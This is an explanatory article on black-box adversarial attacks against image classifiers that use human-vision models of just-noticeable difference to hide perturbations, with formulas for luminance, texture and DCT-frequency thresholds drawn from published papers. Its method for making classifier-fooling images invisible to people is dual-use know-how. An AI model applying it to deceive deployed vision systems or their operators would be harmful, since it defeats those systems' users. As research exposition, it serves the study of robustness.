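# Black-box adversarial attacks on image classifiers limited by models of what people can see

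## What is a black-box attack, and why does a small pixel change not guarantee invisibility?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label such as "tiger cat" or "bus". An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered so that the classifier mislabels it while people still see the original content. The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original. In a typical case from *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), the network VGG-19 labelled a photograph "robin" with 98.23% confidence, but changing pixels by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255 made it choose a wrong label.

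In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the classifier's internals. Such attacks usually need larger perturbations than attacks with full access, which makes them easier to see. One response is to borrow models of human vision from image compression. Researchers developed this approach mainly between 2019 and 2021 on convolutional networks, the family that includes VGG-19. The vision models estimate the just-noticeable difference (JND), the smallest change a person can detect, for each place or each wave pattern in an image. The attacker then puts the changes where people are least likely to notice them.

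### The size of a perturbation

To keep a perturbation small, an attacker needs a number for its size, and most attacks use a p-norm. For a perturbation $\delta$ made up of $d$ separate pixel values, the p-norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

When $p = 2$, this is the l2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images. As $p$ grows without limit, it becomes the l-infinity norm, which measures only the largest single change.

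If a patch has four grey pixels, each at brightness 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, changing them to 103, 97, 103 and 97 gives an l-infinity norm of 3 and an l2 norm of $\sqrt{9+9+9+9} = 6$. Changing only one pixel, to 106, makes both norms 6. An attacker who must keep the l-infinity norm below 4 can use the first perturbation but not the second, whereas any l2 limit allows both or neither.

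A limit on the l-infinity norm lets every pixel change by up to the same maximum amount, written epsilon. Papers give epsilon either in brightness levels or as a fraction of the brightness range, so 16/255 means 16 levels. The customary value for transfer attacks is 16/255, according to *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review that tests many of these attacks under the same conditions.

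### What the attacker can reach

A white-box attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights, and can use them to compute its gradient. For every pixel value, the gradient gives the direction of change that most increases the classifier's error. The simplest gradient attack, the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), takes a single step, moving every pixel value in that direction by a fixed amount, epsilon. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. In a test by Wang, Ge and colleagues, I-FGSM with ten steps and a bound of 16/255 made the network ResNet-50 mislabel 99.6% of the images.

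A black-box attacker has no gradient for the target and must get one, or do without one, in one of three ways.

A transfer attack computes the perturbation on a substitute model that the attacker controls, then tries the result on the target. This can work because different networks share some, but not all, of their mistakes. The same I-FGSM images that fooled the substitute, ResNet-50, almost every time fooled Inception-v3, another convolutional network, 17.7% of the time and ViT, a newer design called a vision transformer, 7.5% of the time. Plain one-step FGSM did worse on ResNet-50 (49.2%) but better on Inception-v3 (32.8%), which suggests that the extra steps mostly fit the perturbation to quirks of the substitute. Later methods transfer much better. The Gradient Relevance Attack, which corrects each step with gradients from neighbouring points, reached 81.9% on Inception-v3 and 46.3%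 on ViT in the same comparison.

In a score-based attack, the attacker sends images to the target classifier and reads the class probabilities it returns. The attacker can make small changes to the image and estimate the gradient from how the probabilities change, or can try random changes and keep those that help. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes such attacks as generally stronger than those that use only the predicted label. It also describes the usual constraint, a limit on how many queries the attacker may send.

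In a decision-based attack, the target returns only its top label. Most small changes don't alter that label, so each query reveals little. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, made this setting practical for large natural images with their Boundary Attack. It starts from random noise that the target already labels wrongly and moves towards the original picture, accepting only steps that keep the label wrong. They argued that this is the setting that matters in practice, since deployed systems rarely reveal their scores. Decision-based attacks need many queries, often up to tens of thousands according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026).

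Black-box attacks need larger perturbations for a different reason in each setting. In a transfer attack, the substitute's gradient agrees only partly with the target's, so the attacker has to change the image more to fool the target. In *Perception Improvement for Free*, one of the founding papers on JND-limited attacks, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) note that a white-box attack can succeed with a very small bound, but they set epsilon to 14 levels in their transfer experiments to get a good success rate. Even then, the Diverse Inputs Method (DIM), a strong attack at the time that randomly transforms the image before computing each gradient, fooled six target networks only 49.5% of the time on average.

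A decision-based attack starts with a very large perturbation and gradually shrinks it, so an attacker who stops early is left with a visible one. Given enough queries, the perturbation can become almost as small as those from white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues ended with a median squared change per pixel value of $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$. This fell between the results of two well-known white-box attacks in the same test, DeepFool at $7.5 \times 10^{-8}$ and the Carlini and Wagner attack at $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$. The rule that black-box attacks need larger changes therefore applies to transfer attacks and to query attacks limited to few queries.

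### What "just noticeable" means

The JND comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how physical stimuli relate to perception. It is the smallest change that an observer detects at a stated rate, often half the time. The definition needs a rate because detection near the limit is a matter of chance, so the same person shown the same faint change ten times will notice it sometimes and miss it other times. Experimenters therefore present changes of many strengths, each many times, and plot the share that the observer detects. The curve climbs from near zero to near one, and the JND is the strength at which it crosses the chosen rate. Under the usual definition, an observer detects a change exactly at the JND half the time, so such a change is not invisible.

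A viewer's answer to "do you see a difference?" depends on temperament as well as eyesight, since a cautious viewer says no when unsure and an eager one says yes. A forced-choice test avoids this problem by showing two images, only one of them altered, and making the viewer pick the altered one, even if they have to guess. Guessing alone gives 50% correct answers on average. A viewer who detects the change on half the trials and guesses on the rest averages 75%, because half of the guesses are also correct. A detection threshold is therefore hard to interpret if it is reported without the test and the rate that define it.

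### Why a uniform bound fits human vision badly

Using a uniform bound means assuming that a given change in brightness is equally visible everywhere. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 attack papers and found that 27 measured perturbations with p-norms, half of those because other papers had done so. To test the assumption, they recruited participants online and showed them photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. The analysis included the 42 of 68 participants who passed the attention checks.

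In the cat image, a change to a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels became noticeable at a median of 35 levels, while a change to a square of 101 by 101 pixels became noticeable at a median of 12. If the l-infinity norm matched perception, these two thresholds would be equal. An epsilon of 16 would allow changes to the square that people typically notice and exclude changes to the rectangle that they typically don't.

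Sen and colleagues tested whether any p-norm could predict when people notice a perturbation. When a perturbation changes $s$ pixel values by the same amount $a$, its p-norm is $a \cdot s^{1/p}$. If a p-norm predicted visibility, two perturbations with the same $s$ would become noticeable at the same $a$, whatever $p$ is. The researchers changed 288 red values in a picture of a cat, either scattered at random or gathered around the eyes. The median level at which people noticed the change was 62 for the scattered dots and 37 for the eyes, so no choice of $p$ fits. In a picture of a panda, changing fewer pixels was even easier to notice. A change to every pixel became noticeable at 9.5 levels, while a change to a 101-by-101 square, with about a ninth of the pixels, became noticeable at 6. The researchers suspect that the square's border stood out against the black-and-white animal.

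Participants set the strength themselves, on their own screens, and could flip back to the original whenever they liked, so the medians are not forced-choice thresholds. The experiment also used only three photographs. These limits mostly affect the absolute numbers. The comparisons are more reliable because the same people made both settings on the same picture by the same procedure.

Where a change sits matters as much as how large it is, and Quan, Guo and Srivastava (2021), in *Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss*, show this with two noisy copies of a single photograph. Both copies have a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 19.46 decibels. PSNR starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes over all $N$ pixel values, and compares it with the largest possible pixel value:

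$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

The two copies have the same PSNR, so they have the same l2 distance from the original. That distance is large, since 19.46 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 27 levels per pixel value. In the first copy, the noise is spread randomly over the whole picture and the grain is obvious. In the second, the noise follows the structure of the image, and the copy looks much cleaner. The researchers chose this one picture as an illustration, so it does not measure how large the effect usually is, but it does establish that noise power alone cannot determine whether a person will see the noise.

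Whether a small pixel change is visible depends mainly on masking, in which texture or contrast already present at the same place hides the change. A shift of ten levels in a few scattered pixels can be invisible in gravel or fur but obvious in a clear sky. Visibility also depends on the brightness of the background (luminance adaptation) and on how fine or coarse the added pattern is, which vision scientists describe with the contrast sensitivity function. Wang, Feng and colleagues argue that transfer attacks look ugly because a uniform bound treats each pixel independently of its neighbours, whereas people judge regions. They replace the single epsilon with a JND map, an array that gives an estimated visibility threshold for each pixel, or each frequency coefficient, of the image under attack.

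### The measures, and the trade between them

Two of the eight common measures describe the attack itself. The other six describe how good the altered image looks, and only the last comes from human viewers.

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | The share of attacked images that the target mislabels |
| Query count | The number of images that the attacker sends to the target during an attack |
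| PSNR | Total noise power relative to the largest possible pixel value, in decibels; higher means less noise |
| SSIM (structural similarity) | Agreement with the original in local brightness, contrast and structure; 1 means identical |
| FSIMc (feature similarity for colour images) | Agreement with the original in low-level visual features, colour included, from 0 to 1; higher is better |
| NIQE (natural image quality evaluator) | How natural the image looks, judged without the original; lower is better |
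| LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) | Distance from the original in the internal features of a neural network; lower means more alike |
| Mean opinion score | The average rating that human viewers give, usually from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) |

Success rates also depend on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder.

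Guo and colleagues note that success and invisibility often conflict, because a stronger perturbation fools more classifiers but is also easier to see. This trade-off is central to transfer attacks, which compute their perturbations without querying the target. When Wang, Feng and colleagues ran DIM with epsilon set to 10 levels, it fooled the six target networks 43.5% of the time, with an FSIMc of 0.880. At 14 levels, the success rate rose to 49.5% and FSIMc fell to 0.816.

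The third quantity is the number of queries, and using more of them can make the change less visible. Quan and colleagues ran SignOPT, a targeted decision-based attack that tries to shrink the l2 norm of the change, against ResNet-50. The median PSNR was 22.36 decibels after 4,800 queries and 29.31 after 12,000, which means that the noise power fell by roughly four fifths. But every query passes through the target's own system, and a decision-based attack sends thousands of nearly identical images, a pattern that a defender can look for.

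## How does a spatial model decide how much each pixel may change?

JND maps come from image compression. A compressor saves space by storing pixel values inexactly, and the picture looks no worse if the error at each pixel is too small for a viewer to detect. *A perceptually tuned subband image coder based on the measure of just-noticeable-distortion* (Chou and Li, 1995) presented an early model of these detection limits for still images, and *Just noticeable distortion model and its applications in video coding* (Yang, Ling and colleagues, 2005) revised it for video. Wang, Feng and colleagues later used the revised model to limit adversarial perturbations.

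A spatial model works directly on pixel values. For each pixel, it computes one threshold from the average brightness of the surrounding area and another from the variation in brightness there, then combines the two with a formula. The combined thresholds form the JND map.

### Background brightness

Experimenters measure luminance adaptation by changing a patch on a plain background until viewers notice. Wu, Shi and Lin (2019), in *A Survey of Visual Just Noticeable Difference Estimation*, illustrate this with a black square whose centre they brighten by 5, 15 or 30 levels. From a distance of four times the picture's height, viewers see no change at 5 levels and can hardly see it at 15, even when they stare. At 30, most see it easily. The threshold on black therefore lies between 15 and 30 levels.

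Other backgrounds have other thresholds. They fall steeply from black to mid-grey, then rise slowly towards white. If $B$ is the average brightness around the pixel, the usual formula for the threshold is

$$LA(B) = \begin{cases} 17\left(1 - \sqrt{B/127}\right) + 3 & \text{if } B \le 127 \\[4pt] \dfrac{3(B-127)}{128} + 3 & \text{if } B > 127. \end{cases}$$

The second line simplifies to $3(B+1)/128$, which is about 2.3% of the background level. This is Weber's law, under which the smallest detectable change is a constant fraction of the background level. In darker areas the fraction varies, and at level 64 it is about 12%.

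Several papers print the first line without its final 3. Wang, Feng and colleagues do so, as do Wu, Shi and Lin, and *Active Image Indexing* (2022) has the same version. The omission changes the threshold everywhere below mid-grey:

| Background level | Threshold with the final 3 | Threshold without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 20.0 | 17.0 |
| 64 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| 127 (mid-grey) | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| 255 (white) | 6.0 | 6.0 |

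The version with the 3 is almost certainly the intended one. *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024), which credits the model to Chou and Li, includes the term, and *GreedyFool* (2020) gives the minimum threshold as 3, at level 127. The version without the 3 also makes no sense as a description of eyesight, because it implies that people can see any change on a background of 127 but miss a change of 3 levels on a background of 128. With the 3 included, the two lines meet. The black-square demonstration doesn't show which version is right, because 17 and 20 both lie between 15 and 30.

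The omission matters most in smooth areas a little darker than mid-grey, such as a plain wall in shadow. At level 100, the shorter formula gives a threshold of 1.9 levels instead of 4.9. An attack using the shorter formula would barely change such a wall, making the perturbation harder to see but also weaker. We can't tell from the printed formula whether the code that Wang, Feng and colleagues ran had the same omission.

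Papers also differ in how they calculate background brightness. Wu, Shi and Lin use the mean brightness of the surrounding region, whereas *GreedyFool* uses the brightest of the nine pixels in a 3-by-3 window. The two methods give the same value on a plain wall but different values in coarse texture.

Even in its correct form, the curve's threshold of 20 levels on black may be too high, at least for changes that line up into long edges. *BBAND Index* (2020) studies banding, the false steps that coarse compression leaves in smooth gradients such as skies. It reports that banding stays visible in very dark areas, so it models brightness masking only for very bright pixels.

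### Texture and edges

The second threshold depends on local contrast, which the model measures with four filters. Each filter is a 5-by-5 grid of weights that compares the brightness on opposite sides of a pixel, in one of four directions. The filter that compares left with right uses only the two columns beside the centre. From top to bottom, the left column has weights of 1/16, 3/16, 8/16, 3/16 and 1/16, and the right column has the same weights with a minus sign. The left weights add up to 1 and the right weights to −1, so the result is the difference between two weighted averages. If the left side has brightness 100 and the right side 180, the result is −80. The model ignores the signs of the four results and uses the largest as the local contrast.

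In Chou and Li's model, as Wu, Shi and Lin present it, the texture threshold is 0.115 times this contrast, so a contrast of 80 gives a threshold of 9.2 levels. Researchers got this factor by measuring the visibility threshold at several contrasts in a viewing test and fitting a straight line to the results.

The straight line rises too far, because human sensitivity to contrast levels off. Wu's group therefore fitted a curve to the measured thresholds. With $LC$ for the local contrast, it is

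$$CM = 0.115 \cdot \frac{16 \cdot LC^{2.4}}{LC^2 + 26^2}.$$

At a contrast of 80, the curve gives 9.6 levels, close to the straight line's value. At a contrast of 200, it gives 15 levels, while the line gives 23.

Neither formula distinguishes edges from texture. A fence post against the sky and a patch of gravel may have the same contrast, but noise disappears in the gravel and shows around the post. *Enhanced Just Noticeable Difference Model for Images with Pattern Complexity* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2017) attributes this difference to how well people can predict what they see. People readily pick up the rule behind a regular structure, such as a straight outline, so they notice when something breaks it. Disorderly texture has no such rule, so viewers can predict little of it and are less likely to notice a disturbance.

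Yang and colleagues therefore lowered the threshold along edges. They found the edges with the Canny detector, a standard algorithm that marks the outlines in an image. Wang, Feng and colleagues write the resulting texture-masking term as

$$TM = \max_{k=1,\dots,4} |x * h_k| \cdot (m_x * l_g),$$

where $x$ is the image, $h_1$ to $h_4$ are the four filters, $m_x$ is the edge map and the asterisk means that a filter slides across the picture. The filter $l_g$ blurs the edge map slightly. It covers 3 by 3 pixels with a standard deviation of 0.5, so each pixel keeps about 62% of its own value and takes the rest from its neighbours. Protection therefore fades out around an edge instead of stopping abruptly.

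The formula needs two corrections before it can be used to rebuild the attack. To protect edges, the edge map must be close to 0 on edges and 1 elsewhere, but a Canny detector normally returns the opposite, which would allow texture-based changes only on the outlines. The formula also lacks the factor 0.115, without which a pixel with a contrast of 52 could change by 52 levels instead of 6. The published attack images don't show the damage these problems would cause, so they are probably mistakes in the write-up.

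### Combining the two thresholds

A pixel in bright gravel benefits from both kinds of masking. Adding the two thresholds in full would overstate the benefit, because the effects overlap, but using only the larger one would ignore the smaller. Yang, Lin and colleagues, in *Just-noticeable-distortion profile with nonlinear additivity model for perceptual masking in color images*, regard the merging of masking effects as the key issue in building a JND model. Their group's rule adds the thresholds and subtracts part of the smaller one:

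$$JND = TM + LA - C \cdot \min(TM, LA), \qquad C = 0.3.$$

Suppose that a pixel's background level is 170 and its local contrast is 52, with no edge nearby. The luminance threshold $LA$ is then 4 levels and the texture threshold $TM$ is 6, and the rule gives

$$6 + 4 - 0.3 \times 4 = 8.8.$$

Chou and Li took the maximum of the two thresholds, which would be 6 for this pixel. Their rule is the special case $C = 1$, while $C = 0$ gives the plain sum of 10. The choice of rule matters most where the two thresholds are equal, because the additive rule then allows 1.7 times as much change as the maximum rule. In a perfectly smooth area the texture threshold is 0, so both rules give the luminance threshold.

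The exact value of $C$ matters less. Wang, Feng and colleagues take 0.3 from the 2005 model, as do Wu, Li and colleagues, whereas Wu, Shi and Lin report 0.25 for the same model. With 0.25, the example pixel could change by 9 levels instead of 8.8.

Later papers have mixed up the two rules. In *AdvJND*, which describes a white-box attack, Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020) credit Yang's additive model but print the maximum. They also square the map to make its large values stand out, then rescale it to fit an ordinary epsilon, so it keeps only relative sizes and loses the absolute thresholds. Squaring also allows relatively more change at edges, which Yang's model was meant to protect. In one example, a small picture of trousers, the changes are concentrated along the outline.

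### Irregular patterns

Edge protection did not necessarily make noise harder to see. Wu, Shi and Lin used five JND models to add noise to copies of one photograph, scaling it so that every copy had a PSNR of 27.72 decibels. Twenty-six viewers rated how much better the original looked than each copy, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 3 (far better). The ratings averaged 1.13 for Chou and Li's model and 1.38 for Yang's, so Chou and Li's older model hid the noise slightly better.

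A likely explanation is that the total noise was fixed, so noise kept away from the edges had to go somewhere else. The researchers saw it in the smooth areas of the Yang copy, and it was also visible in those of the Chou and Li copy. A 2013 model from Wu's group scored 0.34, the best of the five. It predicts each pixel from its neighbours and raises the threshold where the prediction errors form a disorderly pattern. One photograph is not enough to rank the models, but the result suggests that a model also has to find the places where extra noise can go.

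Wu, Li and colleagues replaced this calculation in 2017 with a simpler measure called pattern complexity, which counts the different directions in which brightness changes around a pixel. The model computes the direction of change at each pixel and sorts the directions into bins 12 degrees wide. The width comes from earlier experiments, in which striped patterns interfered strongly with each other when their directions differed by less than 12 degrees. The model then counts the bins that contain at least one pixel from a 3-by-3 window. A diagonal bar on a plain background fills two bins, whereas gravel may fill most of the nine possible.

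The count, $C_p$, enters a second masking term together with the local contrast, $C_l$:

$$M_P = \log_2(1 + C_l) \cdot \frac{0.8 \cdot C_p^{2.7}}{C_p^2 + 0.1^2}.$$

The constants 0.8, 2.7 and 0.1 come from viewing tests. The model takes the larger of $M_P$ and the ordinary contrast-masking threshold from the curve above, then combines it with the luminance threshold by the additive rule.

At a contrast of 80, ordinary contrast masking gives a threshold of 9.6 levels for any pattern. With two directions in the window, $M_P$ is 8.2, so the threshold stays at 9.6. With six directions, $M_P$ rises to 17.8, which makes the threshold nearly twice that of the regular pattern. Without a separate edge detector, the model leaves the threshold unchanged at edges and raises it in irregular texture, so a fixed amount of noise moves from the edges into the texture. In a photograph of a horse, the older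 contrast formula put most of the noise on the horse's outline, while the new model put more of it in the grass.

The researchers tested the model on 12 photographs with 49 viewers, who saw two noisy copies of a picture side by side. Both copies had the same total noise power, but the noise was distributed by a different JND model in each. Viewers scored the better copy from 0 (same quality) to 3 (much better). On average, the new model beat a 2010 model that separates edges from texture by 0.75 points and the 2013 model by 0.37. The 2010 model did slightly better on two pictures. Viewers often disagreed, with standard deviations above 1 point on many pictures.

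These comparisons test where a model puts noise, not whether its thresholds are correct. The researchers scaled each map to produce the required amount of noise, so a model whose thresholds were all double the correct values would have scored the same. In the examples they show, the PSNR was 26.65 decibels, or a typical change of about 12 levels per pixel, which is well above the luminance threshold in most smooth areas.

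Compression tests the size of the thresholds more directly. Wu, Li and colleagues moved each pixel towards the average of its block, by no more than its JND, and then saved the image as a JPEG. The files were 14.3% smaller on average, and viewers rated the pictures about as good as ordinary JPEGs. This only modestly supports using the same thresholds to hide a perturbation, because smoothing removes detail instead of adding noise, and JPEG compression had damaged both versions.

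The viewing tests behind the brightness and contrast formulas used plain backgrounds and controlled contrasts, which are much simpler than photographs. None of them used adversarial noise. The later tests used photographs, but their noise raised or lowered each pixel's value at random.

### Colour

A classifier usually receives three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, but the formulas above describe a single grey value. Wang, Feng and colleagues convert the picture to greyscale, compute one map and apply it to all three channels. *Watermark Anything* also computes its map from brightness alone. Zhang and colleagues treat each channel as a separate grey picture and get three different maps.

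Neither approach accounts for how the channels combine. Under the common conversion to greyscale, green supplies about 59% of a pixel's brightness, red 30% and blue 11%. Suppose the map allows a change of 8.8 levels, and an attack raises red and blue and lowers green by that amount. The brightness falls by only 1.5 levels, but the pixel shifts towards magenta. Experiments with grey patches don't measure how large such a shift must be before people can see it.

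Computing a separate map for each channel may limit changes to blue more strictly than brightness alone requires, because a change in the blue channel affects brightness much less than the same change in a grey picture. Some models are designed for colour, including the one by Yang, Lin and colleagues. Wang, Feng and colleagues chose the simpler greyscale map to show how much structural information alone could improve the images.

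### Learned maps

Hand-built formulas cannot account for what a picture shows. Wu, Shi and Lin point out that people are more sensitive to changes in the parts of a scene they attend to, and that familiarity, for example with faces, affects what they notice. A cheek and a plain wall may have the same brightness and contrast, and so get the same threshold, even though viewers look at the cheek. Spatial formulas also leave out the contrast sensitivity function, because they do not separate fine patterns from coarse ones.

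Recent models try to fill these gaps with neural networks that learn to produce the map from examples. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 model that uses semantic cues, meaning information about what the picture shows, and a 2025 model that adds frequency information. Training such a network is difficult because the training signal has to be indirect. Nobody can measure the correct map directly, since a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 thresholds and each would need its own series of trials with human viewers.

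The older formulas remain in use partly because they need no training. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) uses the 2017 map from Wu, Li and colleagues to control changes to images. The 2017 map is also quick to compute, taking 0.42 seconds for a picture of 256 by 384 pixels on a desktop computer, compared with 3.56 seconds for the 2013 version.

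Zhao and colleagues themselves apply the idea to machines. Their model estimates how far the internal features of a vision network can change before its output suffers. A small network proposes a change to each feature value, and training adjusts the proposals to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda D - M,$$

where $M$ is the size of the change, $D$ is the resulting difference in the vision network's output and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. For a classifier, $D$ compares the class probabilities before and after the change. The training signal thus comes from the network's own responses, with no human viewers involved, so the map cannot indicate what people would see. At equal strength, changes that followed the learned map harmed the network's performance less than random Gaussian noise did.

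## How does a frequency model decide how much each wave pattern may change?

A frequency model sets different limits for a uniform change and a fine checkerboard, even if both change each pixel by the same amount. If an attack raises every pixel in a small patch by 3 levels, the patch becomes slightly lighter, but if it raises and lowers alternate pixels by 3 levels, it makes a checkerboard that is much harder to see from a normal distance. A spatial model doesn't account for this difference because it limits each pixel separately.

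Vision scientists study this difference with gratings, which are light and dark stripes that shade smoothly into each other. A grating's frequency, measured in cycles per degree, is the number of light-dark pairs in one degree of the viewer's field of vision. At 60 cm from a screen, one degree covers about 1 cm. For each frequency, they find the smallest change in luminance (the amount of light from the screen) that viewers can detect. Contrast sensitivity is the background luminance divided by that change, so a sensitivity of 100 means viewers can detect a change of 1%.

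The contrast sensitivity function plots this value against frequency. It peaks at a few cycles per degree and falls slowly towards coarser patterns and steeply towards finer ones. *DCT Basis Function Visibility* (Watson, Solomon and colleagues, 1994) puts the limit of human vision at about 60 cycles per degree.

### The block DCT

To apply this curve to a photograph, a model must first split the picture into wave patterns. Most models use the discrete cosine transform (DCT) on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, as JPEG compression does. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 784 such blocks. The DCT rewrites the 64 pixel values of a block as 64 coefficients, each of which gives the weight of one wave pattern:

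$$X(k_1,k_2)=\sum_{n_1=0}^{7}\sum_{n_2=0}^{7} x(n_1,n_2)\,a(k_1)\,a(k_2)\cos\frac{\pi(2n_1+1)k_1}{16}\cos\frac{\pi(2n_2+1)k_2}{16}.$$

Here $x$ is the pixel value. The indices $k_1$ and $k_2$ run from 0 to 7 and count the half-waves that fit into the block in each direction. Pattern (0,0) is flat, pattern (0,1) is a single gradual change from light to dark, and pattern (7,7) is close to a checkerboard. The scale factor $a(k)$ is $\sqrt{1/8}$, or about 0.354, when $k$ is 0, and 1/2 otherwise.

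The scale factors convert coefficients to grey levels. Changing a coefficient by $\Delta$ adds its pattern to the block with an amplitude of about $\Delta \cdot a(k_1)\,a(k_2)$ grey levels, which is $\Delta/8$ for the flat pattern, $0.177\Delta$ for patterns with one zero index and $\Delta/4$ for all others.

### A threshold for each pattern

In *Luminance-Model-Based DCT Quantization for Color Image Compression*, Ahumada and Peterson (1992) built a formula that predicts each pattern's visibility threshold from its frequency and the brightness of the screen. Deng and Karam (2020) used this formula to limit adversarial perturbations in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*. They assumed a viewer 60 cm from a screen with 80 pixels per inch, so each pixel is $w = 0.0303$ degrees wide.

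The first step is to find the pattern's frequency in cycles per degree. A pattern with $k$ half-waves across 8 pixels has $k/2$ full cycles in $8w$ degrees. Combining the two directions gives

$$f(k_1,k_2)=\frac{\sqrt{k_1^2+k_2^2}}{16\,w}.$$

Pattern (0,1) has a frequency of 2.1 cycles per degree, (1,3) has 6.5 and (7,7) has 20.4.

The threshold for seeing a pattern also depends on orientation. A pattern that varies in both directions is the sum of two slanted gratings, each with half the amplitude. The visual system handles different orientations partly separately, so these two gratings are harder to see than one at full strength. The effect is greatest when the gratings cross at right angles, which happens when $k_1 = k_2$. A standard rule for combining such signals predicts that the threshold then rises by a factor of $2^{0.75} = 1.68$, but Ahumada and Peterson fitted a smaller factor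 of 1.43 to their data.

The complete formula for the threshold $T$, in candelas per square metre, is

$$\log_{10} T=\log_{10}\frac{T_{min}}{r+(1-r)\cos^2\theta}+K\left(\log_{10} f-\log_{10} f_{min}\right)^2,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gratings, with $\sin\theta = 2k_1k_2/(k_1^2+k_2^2)$ for square pixels, and $r = 0.7$. The last term is a parabola in log frequency. $T_{min}$ is the lowest threshold, $f_{min}$ is the frequency at which it occurs, and $K$ sets how steeply the threshold rises on either side.

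All three depend on the luminance $L$. On screens brighter than 13.45 candelas per square metre, $T_{min}$ is $L/94.7$, so a viewer can just detect a change of about 1% at the best frequency. The other two follow power laws up to 300 candelas:

$$f_{min}=6.78\left(\frac{L}{300}\right)^{0.182},\qquad K=3.125\left(\frac{L}{300}\right)^{0.0706}.$$

Deng and Karam used a screen with a maximum of 175 candelas and took $L$ at grey level 128, which gives 87.8 candelas. The threshold is then lowest at 5.4 cycles per degree, where it is 0.93 candelas, and $K$ is 2.87. At twice that frequency the threshold is 1.8 times as high, and at four times that frequency it is 11 times as high. On a dim screen of 10 candelas, the threshold is lowest at 3.7 cycles per degree.

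For pattern (1,3), the parabola raises the lowest threshold by 4% and the orientation factor raises it by another 12%, to 1.085 candelas. In the model, every grey level adds the same amount of light, 175/255 or 0.686 candelas, so the threshold is 1.58 grey levels. Dividing by the scale factor of 1/4 gives 6.32 in coefficient units.

The parabola can't give a threshold for the flat pattern because that pattern's frequency is zero. Ahumada and Peterson instead use the lower of the thresholds for patterns (0,1) and (1,0), which they call a conservative estimate.

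### The printed matrix

Deng and Karam print a matrix of 64 limits for a JND multiplier of 2, in coefficient units. Multiplying each limit by its scale factor gives the matrix in grey levels:

$$\begin{pmatrix}
4.3&4.3&1.5&1.4&1.7&2.3&3.2&4.5\\
4.3&3.1&1.7&1.6&1.9&2.4&3.3&4.7\\
1.5&1.7&1.9&2.1&2.4&3.0&4.0&5.4\\
1.4&1.6&2.1&2.6&3.1&3.9&5.0&6.6\\
1.7&1.9&2.4&3.1&4.0&5.1&6.4&8.3\\
2.3&2.4&3.0&3.9&5.1&6.5&8.3&10.6\\
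3.2&3.3&4.0&5.0&6.4&8.3&10.7&13.5\\
4.5&4.7&5.4&6.6&8.3&10.6&13.5&17.2
\end{pmatrix}$$

The entry for (0,0) is at the top left. For six of the patterns, this table gives the frequency, the limit as Deng and Karam print it, and the conversion:

| Pattern | Cycles per degree | Printed limit | Scale factor | Limit in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), block average | 0 | 34.61 | 0.125 | 4.3 |
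| (0,1) | 2.1 | 24.48 | 0.177 | 4.3 |
| (0,3) | 6.2 | 7.81 | 0.177 | 1.4 |
| (1,3) | 6.5 | 6.32 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| (0,7) | 14.4 | 25.20 | 0.177 | 4.5 |
| (7,7) | 20.4 | 68.78 | 0.25 | 17.2 |

The limits are lowest near the top left, where the frequencies are close to 5.4 cycles per degree, and rise towards the bottom right as the patterns become finer. They also rise towards the top left corner, because the parabola climbs at low frequencies. The scale factors exaggerate the rise in that corner when the limits are in coefficient units. For example, the first two printed limits differ by 10 but allow the same change in grey levels. The scale factors also make the printed limit for (1,3) the smallest, although (0,3) has a lower limit in grey levels.

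A multiplier of 2 sounds like twice the visibility threshold, but here it probably means the threshold itself. Deng and Karam's conversion is

$$t=\lambda\cdot\frac{255\;T}{2\,a(k_1)\,a(k_2)\cdot 175},$$

where $\lambda$ is the multiplier. When $\lambda = 2$, the twos cancel and the pattern's amplitude is exactly $T$. In Ahumada and Peterson's derivation, $T$ is the amplitude at which a pattern becomes visible. Their abstract confuses the matter by referring to peak-to-peak luminance, which is twice the amplitude and would make $\lambda = 1$ the threshold. A revised version of the model, which Ahumada, Watson and Peterson presented in 1993, defines the threshold from zero to peak, and so supports the first reading.

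The numbers are too uncertain to justify two decimal places. They come from an experiment in which 15 people looked at small patterns in pure red, green or blue. For red and green, the standard deviation of thresholds between people was 0.21 log units, a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, so some viewers can detect patterns well below the average threshold. Ahumada and Peterson also found, using a statistical test, that their luminance formulas for $T_{min}$ and $f_{min}$ fitted the data poorly.

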